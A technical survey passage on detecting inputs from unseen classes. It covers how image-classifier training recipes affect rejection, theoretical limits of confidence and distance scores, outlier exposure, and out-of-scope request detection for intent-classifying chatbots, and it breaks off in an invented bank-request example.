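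The trend also depended on the detector. As accuracy rose to 76.19%, AUROC rose steeply for MSP but only modestly for KNN, which measures how close an input's features are to those of the nearest training images. Above that accuracy, AUROC fell markedly for ReAct and SCALE, which alter the network's internal activations before computing a score. It hardly fell for GRAM, which checks whether correlations between features at several depths of the network stay within the ranges found in training. It did not fall for KLM, which compares an input's class probabilities with the average probabilities for each known class.

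### How mixing images affects the logits

MixUp blends two training images and their labels. If a blended image is 70% dog and 30% cat, its target probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. In softmax, the ratio of two probabilities depends only on the difference between their logits, so the loss is lowest when

$$z_{\text{dog}} - z_{\text{cat}} = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85.$$

For an ordinary dog photograph, the loss keeps falling as the dog logit moves further ahead of the others. This pressure gives known inputs long feature vectors and high maximum logits, and blended images remove much of it. CutMix, which pastes a patch of one image onto another and divides the label between the two classes, has a similar effect. Label smoothing also limits the gap between logits, but more loosely. With 1,000 classes and a target of 0.9 for the correct class, the loss is lowest when the correct logit is about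 9.1 higher than each of the others.

If training keeps the maximum logits of known images within a narrow range, those images have less room to score above unseen ones. Krumpl and colleagues looked for this effect in four networks. They set the threshold to accept 95% of ImageNet images and measured how many iNaturalist images, all from unseen classes, each network also accepted.

| Recipe | Accuracy | Unseen images accepted with MLS | Unseen images accepted with ReAct |
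|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 76.2% | 31% | 17% |
| MixUp | 77.6% | 58% | 40% |
| CutMix | 78.6% | 71% | 59% |
| TorchVision 2 | 80.9% | 78% | 89% |

In the same order, the maximum logits of known and unseen images overlapped more and the average feature vector became shorter. ReAct suffered most because it relies on the standard network's typical activation pattern. It clips unusually high activations, and the newer recipes change which activations are high.

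This makes the mechanism plausible, but the four recipes differ in more than the spread of the logits they produce. TorchVision 2, for example, combines MixUp and CutMix with label smoothing, stronger distortions and a running average of the network's weights. To isolate the cause, someone would have to change one of these at a time.

Wang and colleagues tested MixUp with a smaller network. On CIFAR-10, adding MixUp raised accuracy from 95.45% to 95.81%, but the average AUROC of MLS on images from six other collections fell from 94.4% to 86.6%. On their four open-set benchmarks, where the unseen classes came from the same or a closely related collection, the average AUROC rose slightly, from 90.3% to 90.7%. So MixUp made it harder to detect foreign-looking images, but not new classes in familiar-looking ones. On ImageNet, Krumpl and colleagues found that detection got worse on near test sets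 as well as distant ones, so the small-scale result may not carry over.

Label smoothing also has a mixed record, as it helped only on TinyImageNet in the 2021 experiments. TorchVision 2 rejects poorly, but it combines label smoothing with other techniques, so this is little evidence about smoothing alone. A team that adopts either technique to improve accuracy has to measure its effect on rejection separately.

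### Mislabelled images and the overall score

Part of the link between accuracy and rejection is arithmetic. Known test images fall into two groups, those the classifier labels correctly and those it mislabels. If a is the classifier's accuracy, then

$$\text{AUROC} = a \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{correct}} + (1-a) \cdot \text{AUROC}_{\text{mislabelled}}.$$

The first AUROC on the right compares images from unseen classes only with known-class images that the classifier labelled correctly, and the second compares them only with those it mislabelled. Krumpl and colleagues measured both, along with how well each score separates the correctly labelled images from the mislabelled ones.

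| Score | Correct vs. unseen | Mislabelled vs. unseen | Correct vs. mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 90.72% | 67.70% | 84.75% |
| KNN | 89.13% | 83.96% | 63.15% |
| GRAM | 89.67% | 89.66% | 50.03% |

MSP is low for many known images that the network mislabels, so it often fails to separate them from unseen ones. If a network's accuracy rose from 60% to 80% while MSP's first two figures stayed the same, MSP's overall AUROC would rise from 81.5% to 86.1%. The network would be no better at telling unseen images from correctly labeled or mislabeled known ones, but it would mislabel fewer known images. The same change in accuracy would add only about one point for KNN and almost nothing for GRAM, whose score barely depends on whether the label is right.

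Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, had already identified this effect. They trained 396 classifiers, most of them on data in which between 9% and 40% of the labels were wrong, and applied 20 detectors to each. Accuracy and AUROC were most closely related for MSP. Yet its median AUROC for separating mislabelled known images from unseen ones was only about 50%, and this did not improve with accuracy. They concluded that those who claim a better classifier is enough to improve rejection overlook this problem.

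Whether the confusion matters depends on the purpose of the rejection. Rejecting a known image that the network would have mislabelled is useful if the aim is to avoid wrong labels, but it is a false alarm if the aim is to find new kinds of input. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues ask whether a detector should be expected to accept images that the classifier gets wrong.

The arithmetic accounts for only about 2 points of the 18-point rise in AUROC that Krumpl and colleagues found. Accuracy increased by 21 points between the strongest adversarial training and the zero-strength version, and the AUROC gap between the two groups averaged about 10 points across detectors. AUROC also rose and fell in much the same way for both groups (rank correlation 0.87). On the standard network, all 21 detectors separated mislabelled images from unseen ones significantly better than chance. Adversarial training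 must therefore have made unseen images harder to detect in some more direct way, probably by shrinking the gaps between logits.

The exceptions were networks trained with MixUp or CutMix, whose detectors performed about equally well on correctly labelled and mislabelled images. Fewer labelling mistakes would therefore do little to raise their overall AUROC.

### Wrong training labels

The experiments with wrong labels also show that rejection can differ at roughly equal accuracy. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues compared real labelling errors, made by people or web scraping, with two artificial kinds. In one, the chance of an error depended on the class, and in the other it was the same for every image. At the same error rate, all three kinds led to comparable accuracy, but uniform errors damaged rejection most and real errors usually least.

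Their explanation is that real errors cluster in certain classes and in ambiguous images, so a network can learn where to be uncertain and remain confident elsewhere. When errors are uniform, it learns to be less confident about everything, and known images no longer receive higher confidence than unseen ones. This resembles the proposed effect of MixUp, in which training also discourages high confidence on all images. But uniform errors reduce accuracy while MixUp tends to raise it, so the shared problem could not be detected from accuracy alone.

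Even when only 9% of CIFAR-10's training labels were wrong, the median AUROC fell by more than five points. The strongest detectors used distances or other statistics of the features and depended less on the class probabilities. A further test started from networks pretrained on ImageNet and used the Semantic Shift Benchmark's birds and aircraft. Adding wrong labels again made rejection worse, and all 20 detectors were poor at separating mislabelled known images from unseen ones.

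### Matching the detector to the network

Krumpl and colleagues divided the total variation in AUROC by source. The type of test set accounted for 34.22%, mostly because near classes are harder to reject than distant ones. The pairing of network and detector accounted for 21.05%, which is the variation from detectors doing better or worse on particular networks than expected from the average performance of each. The training recipe alone accounted for 9.69% and the detector alone for 7.08%.

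Accuracy is a single number for each network, so its effect on average performance cannot exceed the recipe's 9.69% share. An engineer who knows only which of two networks is more accurate lacks most of the information needed to predict rejection. When the researchers left out the near test sets, on which all the detectors struggled, the pairing's share grew to about a third.

A detector's reputation may also depend on the network its developers used. SCALE had the best average rank over the 56 networks, but its results varied widely. SCALE, ReAct and several other methods had their best or nearly best results on the standard ResNet-50, the usual network for testing new detectors. GRAM ranked second and was more consistent, averaging only 1.7 points below its ResNet-50 result. MSP was among the lower-ranked methods.

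The study also offers little support for the argument that better calibration leads to better rejection. Krumpl and colleagues measured the average mismatch between each network's confidence and its accuracy, and found a rank correlation of only −0.17 with AUROC. Most of that came from the adversarially trained networks, and there was little or no correlation in the other groups. One modern recipe, "D", had a smaller mismatch than the standard network (3.0% compared with 3.6%) but an average AUROC of only 83.5%.

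### The reported reversal on large datasets

Krumpl and colleagues cite Wang and colleagues as finding a negative correlation, at large scale, between accuracy on known classes and the ability to recognise unseen ones. But Wang and colleagues wrote about OOD detection, and they made the claim in one sentence without giving a correlation coefficient. Their accompanying figure compares open-set recognition with OOD detection and doesn't plot accuracy on either axis. The claim adds little to the evidence from the 56 ResNets.

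In the same paper's small-scale results, a network trained with ARPL+CS, one of the specialised methods in the 2021 comparison, labelled 91.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 95.5% for ordinary training. With MLS, it still had a slightly higher average AUROC on the six foreign collections, 95.1% compared with 94.4%. The training method can therefore matter more than accuracy on small datasets too.

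Krumpl and colleagues suggest that earlier studies disagreed because each covered only part of the rise and fall. That may be true of the experiments with wrong labels, in which many networks had low accuracy. It does not fully explain the 2021 results on ResNets of different depths, where both accuracy and AUROC rose as the networks got deeper. The 56 networks all had the same design, so none of them gained accuracy by being deeper. They are therefore not evidence that larger networks trained by the same recipe are worse at rejecting unseen classes.

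### How far the result extends

The fall covers a narrow range of accuracy, since the most accurate of the 56 networks is less than five points above the standard one. It is also an average over 21 detectors, including some that an engineer would never choose for a given network, so it could be smaller or absent with the best detector for each recipe. Krumpl and colleagues also found that performance worsened among the more accurate networks when they replaced AUROC with the share of unseen images accepted at a threshold that accepted 95% of known ones.

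Four vision transformers, each trained by a different method on the same 1,000 classes, were more accurate than the ResNets but no better at detecting images from unseen classes. Detection methods based on distances or feature statistics still worked fairly well, while those that alter activations got much worse. Four networks are too few to establish that detection again rises and then falls as accuracy increases, and comparing them with ResNets reintroduces the design differences that the main experiment removed.

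For networks trained with strong regularisation, Krumpl and colleagues recommend methods such as KNN and GRAM, or testing several detectors on the specific network. An engineer who retrains a classifier for higher accuracy should therefore measure rejection of unseen classes again, because a detector and threshold that worked on the old version may let through far more inputs from those classes on the new one.

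## Can a classifier trained only on known classes recognise a new one at all?

A classifier trained only on known classes can recognise some new ones, but nothing in its training ensures that it will. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) argues that using such a classifier to detect unseen classes is a mistake in principle, which no better score or training method can fix. A confidence score reflects how strongly the classifier favours one known class over the others, not the probability that the input belongs to none of them.

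One of their examples is a network trained to tell cars from trucks. If the features that separate the two also match some features of a dog, the network may confidently label a dog as a truck. Dogs look nothing like trucks, but the training didn't require the network to learn the difference.

### Two bell curves

A small case makes the argument exact. Suppose each input is a single number x, and there are two equally common known classes, "left" and "right". Both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, with means of −1 and 1. By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of "right" against "left" are

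$$\ln\frac{p(\text{right}\mid x)}{p(\text{left}\mid x)} = \frac{(x+1)^2-(x-1)^2}{2} = 2x,$$

so the probability of "right" is 1/(1 + e^(−2x)).

At x = 0 the MSP is 0.5, the lowest value possible with two classes. At x = 10 it is about two billionths below 1. But the known data are densest at x = 0, where their density is 0.24, and at x = 10 their density is only about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹. A threshold on MSP therefore rejects the most typical inputs first and accepts x = 10, 100 and 1,000 with increasing confidence.

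More training data would not help, because these are already the true probabilities. The classifier is perfectly calibrated, and no other classifier can beat its accuracy of 84%. Switching to MLS would not help either, because logits of x and −x give the right log-odds, and the larger of the two also grows with distance from zero.

How well MSP works here depends on where the unseen class lies. The AUROC is about 64% if the unseen inputs centre on 0 with a standard deviation of 1, but almost 0% if they centre on 10, because nearly every unseen input then gets a higher confidence than any known input.

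### What an ideal detector would need

Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection*, write out the quantity that a detector should estimate. If known and unseen inputs arrive in some fixed proportion, the probability that an input x is a known one is

$$p(\text{known}\mid x) = \frac{p(x\mid \text{known})\,p(\text{known})}{p(x\mid \text{known})\,p(\text{known}) + p(x\mid \text{unseen})\,p(\text{unseen})}.$$

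Whatever the proportion of known to unseen inputs, ranking inputs by this probability gives the same order as ranking them by the density ratio p(x | known) / p(x | unseen), which compares how often x occurs among known inputs with how often it occurs among unseen ones.

An ordinary classifier estimates p(y | x), which compares the known classes only with one another. The overall density of the known data cancels out of that comparison, so the classifier can be extremely confident about an input at x = 10 even though such an input is extremely rare. The denominator of the density ratio, which is the density of inputs from unseen classes, is harder to estimate because the training data contain no such inputs.

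Estimating only the numerator of the density ratio, which is how common each input is among the known data, doesn't solve the problem. In an example from Li and colleagues, known inputs follow a normal distribution around 0 and unseen ones follow the same distribution around 2. The density ratio is then e^(2 − 2x), so the lower x is, the more likely the input is to be known. An input at −3 is rare among known inputs but far rarer among unseen ones. Ranking by the density of the known data gives this input a low score and reaches an AUROC of 85.5%, while ranking by the ratio gives it a high score and reaches 92.1%.

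Bitterwolf and colleagues prove that ranking inputs by the density of known data is equivalent to separating known inputs from uniform noise. There is little reason to expect a noise detector to be good at spotting photographs of unfamiliar animals. Density also depends on how finely the data divide into kinds. In another of Li and colleagues' examples, the known data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 of cat. If a model tracks the frequency of every breed, a typical dog looks about 100 times more unusual than a typical cat, although both are known animals.

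### The same mistakes in trained networks

The bell curves lead to low confidence on ambiguous known inputs and high confidence on unseen ones. Li and colleagues found both errors in image classifiers. Many ImageNet photographs contain objects from several known classes, so more than one label is reasonable. These photographs come from the same collection as the training images, but the networks were much less confident about them than about other images of known classes. Confidence separated these ambiguous photographs from images of unseen classes with an AUROC of only about 60%.

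ImageNet networks made the opposite error on images of striped textures, an unseen class. Their confidence on these images was indistinguishable from their confidence on images of known classes, and every score based on logits was near chance at telling the two apart. A small network trained only on cars and trucks had almost the same spread of confidence on images of dogs as on images of trucks.

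Across 14 networks and three sets of unseen images, an MSP threshold that accepted 95% of known images also accepted 66.5% of unseen ones on average. This is poor, but a random score would have accepted 95% of the unseen images, so MSP carries some information about novelty.

Results on text were worse. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It labelled 96.3% of familiar sentence pairs correctly. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, it also accepted 95% to 96% of pairs based on image captions, which is no better than chance. It accepted 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from questions about Wikipedia, depending on the score used. The caption pairs use the same three labels as the training data, so accepting them may well be reasonable. Accepting the Wikipedia pairs is more worrying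 because they come from a different task.

### Measuring distance instead

If confidence ignores how far an input lies from the training data, a natural alternative is to measure that distance. The most common version is the Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how much the features normally vary. With φ(x) again as the feature vector, write μ_c for the average vector of class c, and Σ for the covariance matrix, which records how the features vary within classes and move together. The score is

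$$s(x) = -\min_c\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

This method computes the input's squared distance from each class's average, scaled by how much each feature varies. It then takes the smallest distance and reverses its sign, so that nearby inputs score highest. If two unrelated features have standard deviations of 1 and 10, being 5 units from the average adds 25 to the squared distance for the first feature but only 0.25 for the second. In the bell-curve example, the squared distance to the nearest class is 1 at x = 0 and 81 at x = 10, so a threshold between those values accepts the first input and rejects the second.

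Anthony and Kamnitsas (2024), in *Evaluating Reliability in Medical DNNs*, found a similar advantage in medical images. They trained networks on skin photographs without rulers, then tested them on photographs that contained one. With one of their networks, MSP had an AUROC of 49.3% and Mahalanobis distance 76.9%. By editing the rulers out, they showed that a ruler could raise the network's confidence in a diagnosis. A ruler changes an image's appearance but not its class, so this experiment provides little evidence about rejecting new diseases. Distance was also worse than MSP at separating incorrect diagnoses from correct ones, with an AUROC of 52.7% against 66.3% on breast ultrasound images. They recommend using both kinds of score.

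Measuring an input's distance from the known classes can reveal a new class only if the network's features separate the two. Li and colleagues trained a network on images of aeroplanes, cats and trucks, which it labelled with 95% accuracy, and then tested it on images of dogs. Telling cats from vehicles doesn't require the details that distinguish cats from dogs, and the network's features for cats and dogs overlapped almost completely. Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 53.7%, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

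To estimate how much information the features lose, Li and colleagues built an "oracle" for four ImageNet networks, a linear classifier trained on the features of both known and unseen images. No real detector would have that information, yet the oracle still made errors on held-out images, especially when the unseen classes were similar to known ones. Li and colleagues call the remaining error irreducible for any method that uses those features. That is somewhat too strong, because a linear classifier can draw only a flat boundary and a curved one might do better. Other layers may also keep details that the last layer discards, which is why Anthony and Kamnitsas took their distances from an early layer.

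Even when the features of known and unseen classes differ, a detector may miss the difference. Li and colleagues found the main directions in which the features of known and unseen images varied, and kept only the number of them that gave the best AUROC. This improved Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average, but directions selected to detect one set of unseen images made detection worse on two other sets. Without examples of the unseen classes, a detector can't be limited to the directions that matter, and the others add noise to the distance.

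*Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a similar gap between an oracle and ordinary detectors on other tests. It also reports that one benchmark's "unseen" images included a class from the training data, and that correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. Some apparent detection failures may therefore be due to flawed tests.

### Larger networks and ensembles

Larger networks trained on more varied data learn more features, so they are more likely to learn some that distinguish a new class. At the threshold that accepted 95% of known images, a ResNet-50 scored with MSP accepted 77% of images from similar unseen classes, while a very large vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data accepted 56%. But the large network's oracle still had an error above 5%, and ordinary detectors performed well below the oracle. Li and colleagues conclude that scale reduces the problem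 slowly and does not remove its cause.

Some of the largest gains again come from prior exposure, because the best networks had trained on the full ImageNet, which included the "unseen" test images.

Ensembles address a different kind of uncertainty. An engineer trains several networks on the same data and treats disagreement between them as a sign of novelty, because they should agree where data are plentiful and diverge elsewhere. Li and colleagues object that the disagreement shrinks as the training set grows, even though inputs from unseen classes can still appear. In the bell-curve example, every model with enough data learns log-odds of 2x, so all of them are nearly certain at x = 10. Li and colleagues tested the idea by estimating the uncertainty in the last layer of a network that classifies aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. With more training data, the method got worse at detecting unseen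 classes, and its performance approached that of a single network.

This argument is less conclusive for whole networks than for a last layer, because many different networks can fit the known data perfectly and still give different outputs on unfamiliar inputs. Some useful disagreement could therefore remain even with unlimited data, but it isn't guaranteed for any particular new class.

Combining confidence with distance, by summing the normalised MSP and Mahalanobis scores, helped some networks detect textures but gave no clear advantage on the other two sets of unseen images. Neither score can tell known and unseen inputs apart where their features coincide.

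### Training on sample outliers

The remaining remedies give the classifier examples from outside its known classes. In outlier exposure, the engineer collects outliers and trains the classifier to spread its probability evenly over the known classes when it receives one. The engineer can instead add an "other" class and label all the outliers with it.

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what each method would learn under ideal conditions. With K known classes, outlier exposure leads to the probabilities

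$$q(y\mid x) = p(\text{known}\mid x)\,p(y\mid x,\text{known}) + \frac{1-p(\text{known}\mid x)}{K}.$$

The first factor, p(known | x), is the probability that an input x belongs to a known class. An ordinary classifier doesn't estimate this probability, so the sample outliers are used in place of unseen inputs to estimate it. An "other" class estimates it more directly, since the probability of that class is 1 − p(known | x).

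The bell curves show the difference. Suppose half the training inputs are outliers spread evenly between −20 and 20. The ideal outputs are then:

| Input | Ordinary confidence | Confidence after outlier exposure | Probability of "other" |
|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| x = 1.5 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.12 |
| x = 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Outlier exposure removes the false confidence at x = 10, but that input now gets the same score as the ambiguous known input at x = 0. The "other" class separates all three correctly. Both corrections depend on the choice of outliers. If all the outliers had come from between −20 and −5, both methods would still confidently classify x = 10 as "right".

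Bitterwolf and colleagues tested the methods on networks trained to classify CIFAR-10, using OpenImages, a large collection of ordinary photographs, as the outliers. The table shows the share of unseen images accepted at the threshold that accepted 95% of known ones.

| Method | House numbers | Faces | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, MSP | 48% | 76% | 60% |
| Outlier exposure, MSP | 10% | 0.5% | 54% |
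| "Other" class, scored by its own probability | 2% | 1% | 72% |
| "Other" class, scored by the highest known-class probability | 8% | 6% | 55% |

The methods did not train on any of the three test sets, so the large gains on house numbers and faces show that they can generalise beyond their sample outliers. The methods helped little on CIFAR-100, whose small photographs of animals and objects resemble those in CIFAR-10, and the probability of "other" did worse there than ordinary training. When the researchers swapped the two datasets, every outlier method in the table did worse than ordinary training at rejecting the similar images.

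Li and colleagues show that an "other" class can be narrow when it is learned from few examples. Their network had two known classes, keyboard and porcupine, and learned "other" from cups and skyscrapers. It recognised bottles and cans as "other", but not hamsters and mice, which are more closely related to its known classes. The network was trained on only two kinds of outlier, so this is a weaker test of the method than the OpenImages experiment. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025), a review, similarly concludes that detectors trained on labelled outliers tend to do better than others but need complete and relevant training data.

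Outlier exposure can also reduce a classifier's accuracy on known classes. In Li and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, it improved the detection of most new classes but reduced accuracy by more than 10% on known classes in unfamiliar styles, and accuracy on ordinary test images also fell. Bitterwolf and colleagues found almost no loss on ordinary images, with 95.1% accuracy with outlier exposure and 95.2% without it, so the loss seems to depend on the outliers and the training setup.

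### When detection is learnable

These experiments don't settle whether a better method could succeed without outliers. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) studied this mathematically in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. They define detection as learnable if some training method approaches the lowest achievable error as the amount of known data grows, for every combination of known and unseen data it might face. They proved that detection is not learnable in several settings and identified conditions under which it is.

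Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, extended the results to AUROC. If known and unseen data may be distributed in any way, no method succeeds. One reason is that the two may overlap, so the same input can come from either. But even a guarantee that they never overlap isn't enough for detectors of limited complexity, such as neural networks of a fixed size, when the possible inputs are unlimited. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, showed that the problem remains even without the limit on complexity. Any finite training set fits infinitely many arrangements of known and unseen data, and a point between two training examples may be known in one arrangement and unseen in another.

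A detector trained only on known classes can learn to recognise new ones if every unseen input is guaranteed to lie more than a distance τ from every possible known input. The detector can then accept an input only if it is within τ of some training example. This rule rejects every unseen input, and it wrongly rejects fewer known inputs as training examples accumulate. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that this kind of rule works, and that detection is also learnable without a gap if known and unseen data never overlap and either has a sufficiently smooth density. Fang and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about distant classes, but leave open the theory for classes that resemble the known ones.

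The gap between known and new classes has to exist in the representation the detector receives. Photographs of cats and dogs differ, but the network trained on aeroplanes, cats and trucks maps them to the same place in its feature space. A nearest-neighbour rule applied to those features would lose its guarantee, and training on the known classes does not ensure that the gap survives.

### When an imperfect score is still useful

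Confidence can still be useful. In the bell-curve example, MSP ranked unseen inputs better than chance when they lay between the two known classes. The network that confused dogs with cats had only three classes. A classifier with many classes has learned many more distinctions, and a new class may well differ from the known ones on some of them.

This plausibly explains the benchmark successes, including the correlations between accuracy and rejection. Li and colleagues also found that, among 54 networks, the AUROC of MSP rose almost linearly with accuracy up to about 75%, then varied more, partly depending on the pretraining data. Garov and Chaudhuri also suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have favourable properties, such as a gap between known and unseen inputs.

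Li and colleagues are therefore right that confidence measures a different quantity, but it can still be a useful proxy. How useful it is depends on the unseen class as much as on the classifier, and success on distant classes doesn't show that it will work on similar ones. To test it, an engineer needs samples of the inputs that the system should reject. Those samples could also train an "other" class, which would probably catch more inputs like them than confidence alone. Confidence alone is then most needed for kinds of input that nobody anticipated, and its performance on those is the hardest to check.

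## Can low confidence pick out requests outside a chatbot's scope?

Low confidence can pick out requests unrelated to a chatbot's job, but it often fails on requests that resemble a supported one. Most out-of-scope requests are harmless, such as asking a bank's assistant for football scores or for a type of account the bank doesn't offer. The assistant should reply that it can't help instead of giving an unrelated answer. Researchers have studied this problem longest in intent classifiers, which match each request to one of a fixed list of actions. Many newer assistants instead have a written instruction that describes their job, and a language model or an added filter has to determine from it whether a request is in scope.

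### A dataset with requests that fit no intent

Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, introduced the CLINC150 dataset because none of the public datasets they compared was a workable test of rejection. They paid crowd workers to write questions and commands as they would to an assistant, then grouped these into 150 intents from ten domains, such as banking, travel and cooking. Workers also rephrased requests and wrote new ones for described situations. Each intent has 100 requests for training, 20 for validation (choosing settings) and 30 for testing.

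CLINC150 also has 1,200 out-of-scope requests, including "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom". Some came from workers who tried to write a request for one of the intents but wrote one that fit none of them. Others came from prompts meant to elicit out-of-scope requests, on topics found on Quora, Wikipedia and elsewhere. Only about 69% of the requests written for those prompts were out of scope, so someone who knew all 150 intents had to check them. Workers wrote the in-scope and out-of-scope requests in the same way, so the two are similar in style and a classifier can't separate them by surface differences, as it sometimes can in image benchmarks.

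### A threshold, an extra class or a separate classifier

Larson and colleagues compared three designs. The simplest applies a threshold to the classifier's highest probability, the MSP. Another adds a 151st class trained on out-of-scope examples. The third puts a separate two-class classifier in front, which passes on only the requests it labels as in scope. The table shows the results for BERT, a network trained first to fill in missing words in a large amount of text and then on the labelled requests. Recall here is the share of out-of-scope requests that the system rejected.

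| Design | Out-of-scope training examples | In-scope accuracy | Out-of-scope recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | None | 96.2% | 52.3% |
| Extra class | 100 | 96.9% | 40.3% |
| Extra class | 250 | 96.7% | 59.2% |
| Separate classifier, trained on fewer in-scope requests | 250 | 94.4% | 46.5% |
| Separate classifier, with Wikipedia sentences added | 250 + 14,750 | 96.0% | 40.4% |

The threshold did better than the extra class when that class had 100 training examples, and worse when it had 250. Adding almost 15,000 Wikipedia sentences did not improve BERT's recall, probably because encyclopedia prose looks so little like a request to an assistant. As with images, the sample outliers have to resemble the inputs the system will receive.

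BERT caught 52.3% of out-of-scope requests at one threshold, and a stricter threshold would catch more. Larson and colleagues chose the threshold that scored best on the validation requests, of which 3,000 were in scope and only 100 were out of scope. If every request counted equally in that score, this choice favoured accepting requests. BERT's in-scope accuracy was 96.2%, so it wrongly rejected at most 3.8% of in-scope requests, assuming that a wrong rejection counts as an error.

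Larson and colleagues were more concerned about accepting out-of-scope requests than rejecting valid ones, because users can retry a rejected request but get a completely wrong answer when an out-of-scope request is accepted.

### Does accuracy track rejection in text?

Of the seven classifiers in the study, the more accurate ones were mostly better at rejecting out-of-scope requests, but this depended on the design. The extra class in this table had 250 out-of-scope training examples.

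| Classifier | Accuracy with threshold | Recall with threshold | Accuracy with extra class | Recall with extra class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 88.2% | 18.0% | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| FastText | 88.6% | 28.3% | 89.2% | 32.2% |
| Dialogflow | 90.8% | 26.7% | 91.7% | 28.5% |
| CNN | 90.9% | 30.9% | 91.0% | 34.2% |
| Rasa | 90.9% | 31.2% | 90.9% | 66.0% |
| MLP | 93.4% | 49.1% | 94.1% | 53.9% |
| BERT | 96.2% | 52.3% | 96.7% | 59.2% |

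The correlation between accuracy and recall is 0.94 for the threshold and 0.58 for the extra class. The second figure is lower mainly because Rasa, a chatbot-building platform, had the highest recall in the study despite middling accuracy.

Even the 0.94 is weak evidence that accuracy itself improves rejection, because it comes from seven very different systems, each with its own threshold. The two with the best recall, BERT and the MLP, also used sentence representations learned from large amounts of other text, which could have improved both accuracy and rejection. *Out-of-Scope Intent Detection with Self-Supervision and Discriminative Training* (2021) cites Hendrycks and colleagues' finding that pretrained networks like BERT are inherently more robust to unfamiliar text, though they still have room to improve.

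Recall also changed when accuracy barely did. With 50 training requests per intent instead of 100, BERT's accuracy with a threshold stayed at 96.2%, while its recall rose to 58.9%. The same cut reduced the MLP's recall from 49.1% to 32.4% and Rasa's from 31.2% to 1.0%, although neither lost more than about two points of accuracy. An engineer who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed that Rasa had almost stopped rejecting out-of-scope requests.

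### Requests close to a supported intent

CLINC150's out-of-scope requests are easy for a bank's chatbot to recognize because few of them are about banking. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, checked 100 of them and found only four related to banking and none related to credit cards. They built a harder test from CLINC150's 15 banking intents, keeping ten as known classes and treating five similar ones as unseen, including requests to freeze an account or make a transfer. The classifiers trained on only five or ten examples of each known intent and rejected a request when its MSP was below a threshold.

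RoBERTa, a relative of BERT, was generally the best of the five pretrained networks. With five examples per intent, it rejected 97.0% of the unrelated requests but only 78.4% of the unseen banking ones. Its accuracy on in-scope requests was 83.8% in both tests, which suggests that the threshold was about the same. Judging from the reported precision and the size of the test set, RoBERTa wrongly rejected about 75 of the 500 in-scope requests (15%), so few of its mistakes on these requests were wrong labels.

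The BANKING77 dataset, which has 77 finer-grained banking intents, was harder. Zhang and colleagues treated 27 of them as unseen. Again with five examples per intent, RoBERTa rejected 83.1% of the unseen requests, but in-scope accuracy was only 43.0%. A chatbot at that threshold would reject or mislabel more than half of its in-scope requests. Ten examples per intent raised accuracy to 59.7%, but the share of unseen requests rejected fell to 79.1%.

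Full training on the CLINC150 banking intents made RoBERTa more confident about the unseen banking requests. Similarly, BERT's recall was higher with half the training data. In both cases, extra examples of the known intents may have led the network to assign anything that sounds like banking to one of those intents.

Zhang and colleagues suspected that shared keywords caused the confusion. For example, "credit" and "score" appear both in requests to see a credit score (a known intent) and in requests to improve one (an unseen intent). But when they hid the most common shared words and ran the test again, the network still confused most of the same pairs. One request was left with little more than "what day" and "my water", and the network still labelled it a question about a bill's balance with a confidence of 0.84. Removing a few misleading words is therefore unlikely to solve the problem.

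### New intents and new wording

A classifier's confidence isn't the only signal available for text. A language model can also estimate how likely a piece of text is, and an engineer can reject whatever is too unlikely. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of T words or word fragments x₁ to x_T,

$$\text{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right).$$

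If the model gives every word a probability of 1/50, the perplexity is 50. Unfamiliar text has a higher perplexity.

*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (2021) compares MSP from RoBERTa with perplexity from an early language model, GPT-2, fine-tuned on the same known data. MSP was better at detecting unseen classes. With a news site's five most common categories as the known classes and its other 36 as the unseen ones, MSP had an AUROC of 78.9% and perplexity had 60.2%. With Wikipedia articles, the figures were 88.8% and 75.4%.

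Perplexity detected changes in subject or style better than MSP in 11 of 12 comparisons where the classes stayed the same. In one comparison, networks trained on film reviews were tested on business reviews, with "positive" and "negative" as the classes for both. Perplexity distinguished the two sources with an AUROC of 98.7%, compared with 57.5% for MSP.

Whether MSP failed on the business reviews depends on what the system is for. The classifier labelled 94.4% of them correctly, slightly more than the 93.8% it managed on film reviews, so there was no good reason to reject them. A chatbot should likewise accept a question about a lost card even if it is worded unusually, which favours confidence over perplexity. But MSP stays high on oddly worded requests only if the classifier still recognises the intent.

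### An illustrative case: three requests to a bank

Suppose a bank's intent classifier has four known classes: blocked account, card kept by a cash machine, balance and transfer. The bank freezes accounts by phone, so a request to freeze one is out of scope for the chatbot. The requests and logits below are invented.

| Request | Logits (blocked, card kept, balance, transfer) | MSP | Should the chatbot accept it? |
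|---|---|---|---|
| "Who won the 1966 World Cup?" | (1.0, 0.6, 0.8, 0.9) | 0.29 | No |
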